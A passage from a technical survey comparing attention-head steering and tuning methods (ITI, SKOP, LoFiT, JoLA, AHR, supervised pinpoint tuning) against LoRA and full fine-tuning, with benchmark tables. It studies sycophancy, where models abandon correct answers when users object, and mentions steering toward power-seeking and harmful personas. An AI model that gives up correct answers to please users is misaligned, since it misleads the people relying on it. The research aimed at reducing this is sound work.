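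The quadratic rule also helps to explain why ITI should leave most heads unchanged. According to *IDEEA*, steering heads whose probes are no better than chance adds noise, which makes the model less useful without producing the intended behavior. This can be true even though random directions barely disturb LLaMA-7B (a KL of 0.02 at a strength of 20), because that test covered only the 48 selected heads. If shifts at different heads are unrelated, KL should grow roughly in proportion to the number of heads. Steering all 1,024 would then multiply it by about 21, to roughly 0.4, which could do real damage to the model.

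### Does ITI help or harm performance on other benchmarks?

Li et al. and Yin et al. both tested how edits made with TruthfulQA affected performance on three other benchmarks, and they got opposite results for ITI. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge with trivia questions, Natural Questions tests it with real Google searches, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The table shows accuracy in percent.

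| Model and edit | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, no edit | 89.6 | 46.6 | 35.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, ITI | 91.1 | 51.3 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat, no edit | 76.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat, ITI | 72.7 | 60.6 | 37.3 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat, LoFiT | 76.7 | 64.4 | 40.5 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat, LoRA | 73.5 | 62.0 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat, RED | 74.9 | 63.3 | 35.4 |

ITI improved all three scores for LLaMA-7B and lowered all three for Llama 2-7B-Chat. LoFiT left them about the same or raised them slightly, while LoRA and RED each lowered the score on at least one benchmark by several points.

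One possible cause is the difference between the models. LLaMA-7B is a base model, while Llama 2-7B-Chat was further trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. ITI disturbed the instruction-tuned Alpaca and Vicuna more than it disturbed LLaMA-7B, so it may also have disturbed Llama 2-7B-Chat more.

Yin and colleagues used $\alpha = 15$, the value that Li and colleagues had chosen in their sweep, so a higher nominal strength is an unlikely cause. However, ITI multiplies $\alpha$ by the standard deviation of each head's outputs, so the same $\alpha$ can produce a stronger edit in another model.

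The evaluations may also differ. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a plausible false answer to each question, then checked whether the model gave the true answer a higher probability. Yin and colleagues used the same question sets, but before any edit, Llama 2-7B-Chat scored 13 points lower than LLaMA-7B on TriviaQA and 16 points higher on Natural Questions. Chat training could have caused these opposite differences, but so could different prompts or scoring.

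This test also resembles TruthfulQA more than ordinary question answering does, because the model has to rank a true answer above a tempting false one. LLaMA-7B scores 46.6% on Natural Questions, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it often gave the invented answer a higher probability than the real one. ITI could improve this score by making plausible falsehoods less likely, without making the model better at writing correct answers itself.

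The gain on MMLU is harder to explain this way, because MMLU has its own answer options. Li and colleagues attribute it to similarities with TruthfulQA's format and distribution. Some edits may also help slightly when weak and do harm only when stronger. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) reports that several methods slightly raised scores on MMLU-Pro, a variant of MMLU, at low strengths and lowered them at high ones. The paper compares the improvement to the benefit that small amounts of random noise sometimes bring. But those methods don't edit heads, and the 4.5-point gain on MMLU is more than slight.

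Running ITI on both models with the same code, over a range of strengths, would distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does this, the gains on LLaMA-7B are weak evidence that ITI preserves general knowledge in other models.

Other head-level edits have side effects too. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* describes V-Steer, a method that rescales value vectors at selected heads. At its default strength, V-Steer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 66.1% to 57.6%. Limiting the edit to selected heads nearly eliminated repetitive, collapsed outputs but didn't prevent this loss.

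*Steering at the Source* (2026) found that changing a model's personality by steering a few style-related heads generally harmed performance less than steering a larger component, as measured by MMLU, perplexity and a test of instruction following. The exception was steering toward harmful personas, where broader edits sometimes lowered MMLU and instruction-following scores less. The paper suggests that harmful responses involve more than style and partly depend on the same circuits as factual reasoning.

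### When steering draws attention away from the question

Methods that steer attention can fail differently from methods that shift activations. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) found that strong activation edits made text repetitive or nonsensical. It found that changing attention weights kept text fluent, but one such method, SpotLight, made answers much less relevant.

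*Don't Lose Focus*, published in May 2026, examines how this happens when steering changes a head's queries. The edit adds $\lambda r$ to the query at every token, where $r$ is a difference of means and $\lambda$ is the strength. The attention score for token $j$ then changes by

$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $k_j$ is the token's key and $d$ is its length. Adding the same amount to every score has no effect after the softmax, so only differences between keys matter. If $r$ matches the keys of unimportant tokens better than those of important ones, attention moves to the unimportant tokens.

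A head's focus set is the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of its attention, and the remaining tokens are its tail. On ordinary tasks, the focus set usually contained fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens. At $\lambda = 4$, steering toward power-seeking reduced the focus set's share of attention by at least 0.1 in 31% of the cases measured across heads and generated tokens.

Steering can make a model worse at arithmetic problems. In one problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the model has to find the total with a tip. When steered toward power-seeking, the model answered that the cost of the pizza wasn't provided. On 100 GSM8K problems, steering at a strength of 5 lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%, and 11% of the responses included a false claim that information was missing.

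### Removing the harmful part of the edit

Preventing all changes in attention would disable query steering, because query steering works only by changing attention. Removing directions that covered just 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect. The researchers' method, steering via key-orthogonal projections (SKOP), instead targets the movement of attention from the focus set to the tail.

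SKOP first runs the unedited model on 4,000 ordinary examples. For each head, it subtracts the keys of tail tokens from those of focus tokens and averages the products of these differences in a matrix:

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[(k_{\text{focus}}-k_{\text{tail}})(k_{\text{focus}}-k_{\text{tail}})^\top\right]$$

It then finds the main directions $U$ of this matrix, enough to cover 90% of its total, and removes them from the steering vector:

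$$\tilde r = (I - UU^\top)\,r$$

In an invented example, a head has two focus tokens and one tail token, and the steering vector is $(-1, 1)$. The first coordinate accounts for exactly 90% of the difference between focus and tail, so SKOP removes it from the steering vector, leaving $(0, 1)$. The last two columns show the change in each token's score, ignoring $\lambda$ and $\sqrt{d}$.

| Token | Key | Original vector | After SKOP |
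|---|---|---|---|
| Focus token 1 | (3, 1) | −2 | +1 |
| Focus token 2 | (3, −1) | −4 | −1 |
| Tail token | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The original vector lowers both focus tokens' scores relative to the tail. The new one mostly shifts attention from one focus token to the other, so it can still steer the model. The researchers suspect this shift produces most of SKOP's remaining effect, but they haven't ruled out other causes.

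### The heads that steer most also cost most

SKOP changes the steering vectors only at the riskiest 20% of heads and leaves the others as they were. A head's risk score is

$$R = \frac{r^\top \Sigma\, r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

which measures how strongly a steering vector of a given length would disturb the balance between focus and tail. Unlike probe accuracy, this score takes into account what the edit might damage.

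The researchers steered different groups of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward truthful answers at the same strength. The last column shows the average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K.

| Edit | True × Info (%) | Accuracy on other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Original vectors at all heads | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| Original vectors at the riskiest 20% only | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Original vectors at the other 80% only | 58.2 | 56.6 |
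| All heads, with shorter vectors at the riskiest 20% | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| All heads, with SKOP at the riskiest 20% | 64.1 | 62.6 |

Steering the riskiest fifth of the heads gained 8.4 points on TruthfulQA but lost 29.1 on the other tasks, or 3.5 points lost for each point gained. Steering the remaining heads lost only 1.3 points per point gained, but leaving out the risky heads also gives up a good part of the TruthfulQA gain. SKOP kept nearly all of that gain and avoided most of the losses. Shortening the vectors at the risky heads by the same amount as SKOP does didn't work nearly as well, so SKOP's advantage comes from removing particular directions, not from weakening the edit.

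Another test split each risky head's vector into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes. By itself, the kept part produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21% of its damage. The removed part produced 20% of the gain and 63% of the damage.

SKOP also did less harm than ordinary query steering on long prompts. Without steering, the model found a fact in 16,000 tokens of text 97.8% of the time. Steering it to put its answers in quotation marks reduced this to 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

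### What this means for head-output edits

In its main comparison, *Don't Lose Focus* applied ITI to every head, omitting the selection step meant to limit side effects. It also chose each method's strength to maximize steering, without considering these effects. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ITI raised True × Info from 46.1% to 66.8%, but accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over edits toward four different behaviors, fell from 75.2% to 20.6%. This shows how much damage a strong edit at every head can do, but it doesn't show how ITI performs with 48 heads.

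SKOP's advantage doesn't depend on a close match between its calibration examples and the tests. Some of those examples came from GSM8K, which was also one of the four tests of general ability. But when the researchers calibrated SKOP on reading comprehension alone, its average accuracy on the four tests was 42.7%, compared with 26.6% for ordinary query steering.

SKOP can't be applied directly to ITI or LoFiT because they add their offsets after a head has computed its attention weights. The offsets could still redirect attention in later layers by changing the residual stream, from which heads compute their queries. To test whether this accounts for any of ITI's losses, one could compare attention in those layers before and after an edit, using prompts that contain the facts needed for the answer.

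## How does head-level tuning compare with LoRA, ReFT and full fine-tuning?

With a few hundred training examples, LoFiT is about as accurate as LoRA if researchers tune LoFiT's settings for each task. If they choose the settings in advance, LoFiT can do much worse, sometimes worse than the unedited model. Few of these comparisons include full fine-tuning. In the main one that does, on models that give in to users' objections, training the weights of selected heads worked better than training the whole model.

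### LoFiT with 10% of the heads

Yin and colleagues compared LoFiT with LoRA, RED and ReFT on the same small training sets, with LoFiT this time editing 10% of the heads. They tuned each method's learning rate on validation data. The table gives the average of four scores: MC1 and MC2 on TruthfulQA, and exact match on MQuAKE and CLUTRR.

| Method | Numbers in the finished edit (Llama 2-7B) | Gemma-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
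|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT | 12 thousand | 75.9 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| RED | 262 thousand | 75.2 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| ReFT | 2.10 million | 70.5 | 70.5 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 4.19 million | 77.1 | 72.6 | 75.1 |

LoFiT averages 75.2 across the three models, LoRA 74.9 and RED 74.7. These differences are too small to rank the methods, because the test sets have only hundreds of questions and each result is an average over two random seeds.

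ReFT's overall average is clearly lower, but only because of TruthfulQA, which counts twice in that average. Its MC1 score on TruthfulQA averages 49.5%, compared with 57.8% for LoFiT. One possible reason is that ReFT edited only the first and last tokens of each TruthfulQA input, while LoFiT edits every token. MC1 depends on the probability of every token in an answer, so editing two positions has less influence on it. On MQuAKE, ReFT has the highest average of the four methods, at 76.0%, and LoFiT has the lowest, at 74.6%.

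Yin and colleagues also tested the two Llama 2 models on four common fine-tuning benchmarks: SIQA (social situations), ARC-Challenge (school science), BoolQ (questions about a passage) and SVAMP (short math problems). LoFiT averaged 60.7% on the 7B model and 69.1% on the 13B model, 1.3 points behind LoRA both times. Yin and colleagues suggest that these tasks rely on knowledge memorized in pretraining, and that extra parameters help bring it out. This doesn't explain the largest gap, which is on SVAMP with the 7B model, because those problems need little outside knowledge. LoFiT scored 52.3% there and LoRA scored 56.7%, a difference of about 13 of the 300 test problems.

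A smaller version of RED edits only the second half of the layers and trains 131,072 parameters in Llama 2-7B, close to the total for LoFiT's two runs. LoFiT beat it by about two points on both models. However, this choice of layers is arbitrary, and RED might have done better with a different half.

On MQuAKE and CLUTRR with Llama 2-7B, LoFiT was more accurate than LoRA and RED when trained on 100 examples or fewer. With 300 to 1,000 examples, the three methods were about equally accurate.

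### Why does LoFiT do worse in JoLA's tests?

Lai and colleagues got a much less favorable result for LoFiT. They gave each method 200 training examples per task and used two newer instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reasoning column shows the average score on eight commonsense tasks. MMLU-Pro is an exam in 14 subjects with ten options per question. BLEU measures how closely generated text matches reference texts, here on four writing tasks.

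| Method | Llama: reasoning | Llama: MMLU-Pro | Llama: BLEU | Qwen: reasoning | Qwen: MMLU-Pro | Qwen: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.7 | 40.0 | 12.6 | 78.7 | 37.2 | 14.0 |
| LoFiT | 56.2 | 27.8 | 11.9 | 69.9 | 43.1 | 12.3 |
| RED | 46.2 | 37.3 | 11.2 | 71.5 | 38.8 | 12.8 |
| ReFT | 66.0 | 40.9 | 12.6 | 72.7 | 47.7 | 16.0 |
| LoRA | 66.6 | 42.1 | 13.3 | 78.3 | 46.2 | 19.5 |
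| JoLA | 70.6 | 47.0 | 17.1 | 82.4 | 51.6 | 24.0 |

LoFiT lowered Llama's MMLU-Pro score by 12 points, while LoRA raised it by 2 and JoLA raised it by 7. On Qwen, every method except JoLA made commonsense reasoning worse.

Yin and colleagues also used three of the commonsense tasks, so we can compare the two papers directly. The scores are percentages.

| Model and training examples | Method | SIQA | ARC-Challenge | BoolQ |
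|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, 100 (Yin and colleagues) | No training | 48.3 | 45.9 | 77.4 |
| | LoRA | 59.8 | 50.6 | 80.8 |
| | LoFiT | 59.3 | 50.3 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 200 (Lai and colleagues) | No training | 42.8 | 59.6 | 42.0 |
| | LoRA | 63.4 | 70.1 | 56.4 |
| | LoFiT | 56.4 | 57.1 | 43.7 |

LoFiT is within half a point of LoRA on all three tasks in one paper but 7 to 13 points behind it on the same tasks in the other, so the tasks can't explain the difference.

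A more likely explanation is how the papers handled hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. Yin and colleagues searched for good settings for each model and dataset. Lai and colleagues considered this impractical for 26 tasks, so they ran every baseline with five sets of settings and reported the average. For JoLA, they list one learning rate for all tasks. Averaging lowers the score of a method that works well with some settings but very poorly with others. For example, if three of the five settings scored 42% and the other two made the model's answers almost useless, at 6%, the average would be 27.6%. That is almost exactly LoFiT's result on MMLU-Pro, even though a user who tuned the method would have matched LoRA's accuracy.

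Some of the settings look unsuitable because their learning rate seems too low. Lai and colleagues tried LoFiT with 32, 64 and 128 heads, which is close to the range that Yin and colleagues used, and with learning rates of 0.0005 and 0.005. Yin and colleagues had trained their offsets at rates from 0.005 to 0.02. Five passes over 200 examples in batches of eight give 125 updates. AdamW's steps are about the size of the learning rate, so these updates can move an offset's entries by at most about 0.06 at a rate of 0.0005, compared with 0.6 at 0.005. If the lower rate applied to the offsets, at least two of the five settings must have used it.

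But a low learning rate would leave the model close to where it started, so it can't explain why LoFiT pushed MMLU-Pro scores below those of the unedited model. In physics, accuracy fell from 24% to 7%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Some settings probably disturbed the model so much that it stopped giving answers in the required format. Separate results for each setting would show whether that happened.

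The format of the answers affects the whole comparison, because Lai and colleagues count only exact matches. The effect is clearest on WinoGrande, a commonsense task with two options, where guessing would give 50% but the unedited Llama model scored 43.9% and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 29.8%. Whichever method is used, part of what the model learns from the 200 examples is therefore how to phrase an answer. BoolQ has the same problem, and its prompts also differ between the papers. Yin and colleagues' prompt includes the passage the question is about, while the one Lai and colleagues list doesn't.

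Instruction tuning doesn't seem to be the main problem for LoFiT. Yin and colleagues also used it to fine-tune Llama 2-7B-Chat, which then scored 54.5% on MC1, compared with 51.3% with LoRA and 54.0% with RED.

LoFiT can match LoRA when there is enough validation data to tune it, while JoLA does well without tuning for each task, which helps when labelled examples are scarce. Lai and colleagues' results don't show that JoLA would still beat a carefully tuned LoRA.

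### JoLA on smaller and larger models

Lai and colleagues also compared JoLA with LoRA on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each cell gives percent accuracy without training, with LoRA and with JoLA.

| Model | WinoGrande | SIQA | MMLU-Pro physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.5 / 29.1 / 49.3 | 23.3 / 31.9 / 37.8 | 3 / 12 / 19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.1 / 43.3 / 56.7 | 27.3 / 50.1 / 63.1 | 8 / 21 / 32 |
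| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.8 / 56.5 / 70.3 | 51.3 / 61.8 / 72.2 | 32 / 38 / 45 |

JoLA scored highest in every comparison. With JoLA, the 1B model's accuracy on WinoGrande rose from 2.5% to 49.3%, which is no better than guessing. The training taught the model to choose one of the two options in the right format, but apparently nothing about which one is correct. LoRA didn't teach it even the format. The 70B model's gain to 70.3% must include some real improvement in the answers.

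In Lai and colleagues' multiple-choice results, JoLA's average lead over LoRA across these three tasks and a law exam is 9.3 points on the 1B model, 10.6 on the 3B model and 10.0 on the 70B model. This gives little support to their claim that larger models benefit more because they have more redundant heads.

### One number per head against LoRA

Oikarinen and colleagues tested attention head reweighting (AHR), which trains one multiplier per head, against LoRA and two related methods. The next table shows percent accuracy with 10 and 100 training examples, averaged over four models from GPT-2 XL to Qwen3-8B and ten random draws of examples.

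| Task | LoRA, 10 | AHR, 10 | LoRA, 100 | AHR, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 88.3 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| Topics of news articles | 78.2 | 76.5 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| Emotions in tweets | 49.8 | 50.3 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| Phishing addresses | 66.8 | 79.4 | 88.0 | 87.4 |
| Hateful comments | 56.9 | 72.8 | 75.9 | 74.7 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 69.6 | 79.7 | 94.3 | 92.8 |

With ten examples, AHR leads by 10 to 16 points on the last three tasks, but by an average of only half a point on the first three. AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that distributes its parameters among the weight matrices during training, comes closer to AHR on the last three tasks. It scores 73.6%, 64.8% and 72.3%, which is 6 to 8 points below AHR.

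With 100 examples, LoRA overtakes AHR on all three of these tasks and, narrowly, on emotions in tweets. On hateful comments, the additional examples improve LoRA by 19 points but AHR by only 2, so a single multiplier per head seems to reach its limit on that task after very few examples.

How the settings were chosen may contribute to AHR's early advantage. Oikarinen and colleagues used no extra validation data, so with ten examples they judged each setting on two examples at a time. This makes the choice close to random, which favors a method that does little harm when its settings are poor. Some settings may also have been unsuitable for LoRA. The paper lists the learning rates as 0.03, 0.003 and 0.003, where the second 0.003 is probably a misprint for 0.0003. If 0.003 was the lowest rate, LoRA trained at rates at least three times higher than those that worked best for Yin and colleagues.

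Oikarinen and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning on some of the datasets. They report that it did considerably worse than the other methods and took much more computation, but they give no scores.

### Training the weights of selected heads

One can also choose heads carefully and train all their weights, instead of adding an offset to a head. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They studied one form, in which a model answers a question, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model apologizes and often abandons a correct answer.

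To find the responsible heads, they used path patching with two versions of the user's reply, one with "I don't think" and one with "I do think". A head scored highly if swapping its output on the first version for its output on the second lowered

$$F = \frac{y(\text{Apologies})}{y(\text{Apologies}) + y(\text{Yes})}$$

where $y$ is the logit of a possible opening word, after normalization. About 4% of the heads had a notable effect. When the researchers replaced the outputs of more and more of these heads with averages, the share of challenges to which Llama 2-13B-Chat responded with an apology fell from 100% to 18%. The unedited model therefore does seem to rely on them, which a successful edit alone can't show.

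Chen and colleagues' method, supervised pinpoint tuning (SPT), trains the query, key, value and output weights of the top heads and freezes everything else. In models whose heads share keys and values, it trains only the query and output weights. In the training conversations, an assistant keeps its correct answers when challenged and corrects its wrong ones. Chen and colleagues also used these conversations to fine-tune all of each model's weights.

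In the table, "stands firm" is the percentage of challenges after which the model doesn't wrongly admit a mistake, and "stays correct" is the percentage of correct answers that it keeps.

| Model | Heads tuned | Measure | No training | Full fine-tuning | SPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 32 | Stands firm | 1.4 | 59.1 | 70.7 |
| | | Stays correct | 21.2 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama 2-13B-Chat | 64 | Stands firm | 0.1 | 61.6 | 71.9 |
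| | | Stays correct | 18.9 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2-70B-Chat | 192 | Stands firm | 0.2 | 65.5 | 82.5 |
| | | Stays correct | 23.7 | 86.1 | 91.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32 | Stands firm | 4.7 | 52.5 | 69.7 |
| | | Stays correct | 63.6 | 78.5 | 84.7 |

SPT matched or beat full fine-tuning on every model and preserved other abilities far better. Full fine-tuning lowered Llama 2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.7% to 14.6%, while SPT lowered it only to 23.5%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, full fine-tuning cut Mistral's accuracy from 65.8% to 8.2%, which is so far below chance that the model must often have stopped giving usable answers.

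SPT seems to have taught the 13B model something better than never changing its answers, which could also earn a good score. The model answered 47.0% of questions correctly at first and kept 86.7% of those answers after the challenge, or 40.8% of all questions. Its accuracy after the challenge was 47.5%, so it must have corrected its answers to nearly another 7% of questions, or roughly one in eight of those it first got wrong.

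SPT's advantage over full fine-tuning doesn't have to come from its choice of heads. Chen and colleagues also trained LoRA on the 13B model, across the network:

| Method (Llama 2-13B-Chat) | Stands firm | Stays correct | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1 | 18.9 | 64.2 | 33.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.6 | 84.1 | 60.9 | 25.3 |
| LoRA | 70.0 | 79.7 | 66.0 | 37.9 |
| SPT | 71.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 35.5 |
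| LoRA on SPT's heads only | 86.3 | 86.2 | 66.7 | 36.9 |

Without selecting any heads, LoRA preserved the model's other abilities as well as SPT did. The model kept fewer correct answers with LoRA than with SPT, but restricting LoRA to SPT's heads closed that gap and made the model stand firm much more often. This result is the strongest evidence for selecting heads in these experiments, although Chen and colleagues report no matching test of LoRA on random heads.

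The SPT study trained the full weights of 64 random heads, five times. On average, the model then stood firm 60.1% of the time and stayed correct 74.1% of the time, with standard deviations of 7.4 and 4.7 points. Random heads achieved more than 80% of SPT's improvement on both measures, similar to the result for LoFiT's trained offsets. The 64 random heads also did better than the top 16 heads, which scored 55.2% and 69.0%, so the number of heads mattered at least as much as choosing the right ones.

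Chen and colleagues also compared SPT with a method called DARE. They took the fully fine-tuned model, discarded a random 98.71% of its weight changes so that both methods changed equally many weights, and multiplied the rest by about 78. The resulting model behaved almost exactly like the fully fine-tuned one, including the damage to other abilities. They conclude that one has to identify the relevant parts before tuning. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the multiplication is meant to preserve the overall effect of the original changes, so the damage should survive too.

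The training also carried over poorly to another form of sycophancy. The original 13B model chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion on 83.5% of questions about philosophy, politics and language research. SPT reduced this to 81.3% and full fine-tuning to 80.7%.

Two papers use pinpoint tuning as a baseline. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) combines it with LoRA at the top 48 heads and compares it with a method that corrects individual neurons. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, compare it with reinforcement learning that needs no correct answers. For each question, their method samples 64 responses, each with an answer and a guess at how popular that answer will be. It rewards answers that are more common than predicted.

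Mytsyk and colleagues' method reduced the share of answers that SmolLM3-3B changed under pressure from 23% to 4%. They describe this result as comparable to pinpoint tuning and to ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic examples, so selecting heads seems to have brought no large advantage. But with 100 test questions and one training run per method, they could easily have missed a difference of a few points. Their method also took considerably more computation, so it makes most sense when labelled examples are hard to get.

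### What does a small edit save?

The clearest saving is in storage. At two bytes per number, LoFiT's finished edit for Llama 2-7B takes up about 25 kilobytes, compared with 8.4 megabytes for LoRA, 134 megabytes for SPT and 13.5 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned copy. Storing a separate version for each of 1,000 customers would therefore take 25 megabytes with LoFiT and 13.5 terabytes with full fine-tuning. But LoRA would need only 8.4 gigabytes, which also fits on a laptop.

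Training with AdamW at full precision takes 12 extra bytes of memory per trained parameter, to store a gradient and two running averages. This adds up to 81 gigabytes for all of Llama 2-7B's weights, 50 megabytes for LoRA and less than 2 megabytes for LoFiT's first run. Since the model itself takes up 27 gigabytes at full precision, switching from LoRA to LoFiT saves almost no memory.

Computation falls much less, because training even a single offset requires passing gradients back through every layer after it. Running the model on an example, passing gradients back through it and computing the gradients of its weights each take roughly the same amount of work. Full fine-tuning does all three, while LoRA and a single run of LoFiT save about a third of the work by mostly avoiding the last. But LoFiT needs two runs, so with the same number of passes through the data it can take about four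 units of work per example, compared with three for full fine-tuning. The second run takes somewhat less computation if none of the selected heads is in an early layer. JoLA avoids the extra run, and Lai and colleagues report that it usually finished within two hours on one A100 graphics card with 200 examples. SPT has its own selection stage, which uses path patching to test each of the 13B model's 1,600 heads.

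Training fewer parameters should also reduce overfitting, and the results for LoFiT and AHR with very small datasets are consistent with this. But parameter count alone is a poor guide to results, because the learning rate, the form of the edit and the number of training steps can matter more. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA trained about 66 million parameters on 200 examples and improved commonsense reasoning by 13 points, while RED trained a few hundred thousand and made it 7 points worse. In Llama 2-7B, SPT trains 16 times as many parameters as Yin and colleagues' version of LoRA, yet it did little damage to other abilities.

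### Larger training sets

The tests of LoFiT, JoLA and AHR stop at 1,000 examples or fewer, so they don't show what happens with many thousands. AHR falls behind first, at roughly 100 to 300 examples. LoFiT still matched LoRA at 1,000 on two tasks. Lai and colleagues found JoLA ahead of its competitors from 100 to 1,000 examples on SIQA and WinoGrande, again with averaged settings for the others.

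With enough data, I expect LoRA and full fine-tuning to outperform LoFiT on tasks that require new skills, because overfitting matters less and LoFiT's fixed offset can't adapt to the text. For a simple change in behavior, training a few thousand numbers might be enough however much data there is. Extending Yin and colleagues' learning curves to 10,000 or 100,000 examples, with separate tuning at each size, would show at what point, if any, LoFiT falls behind.
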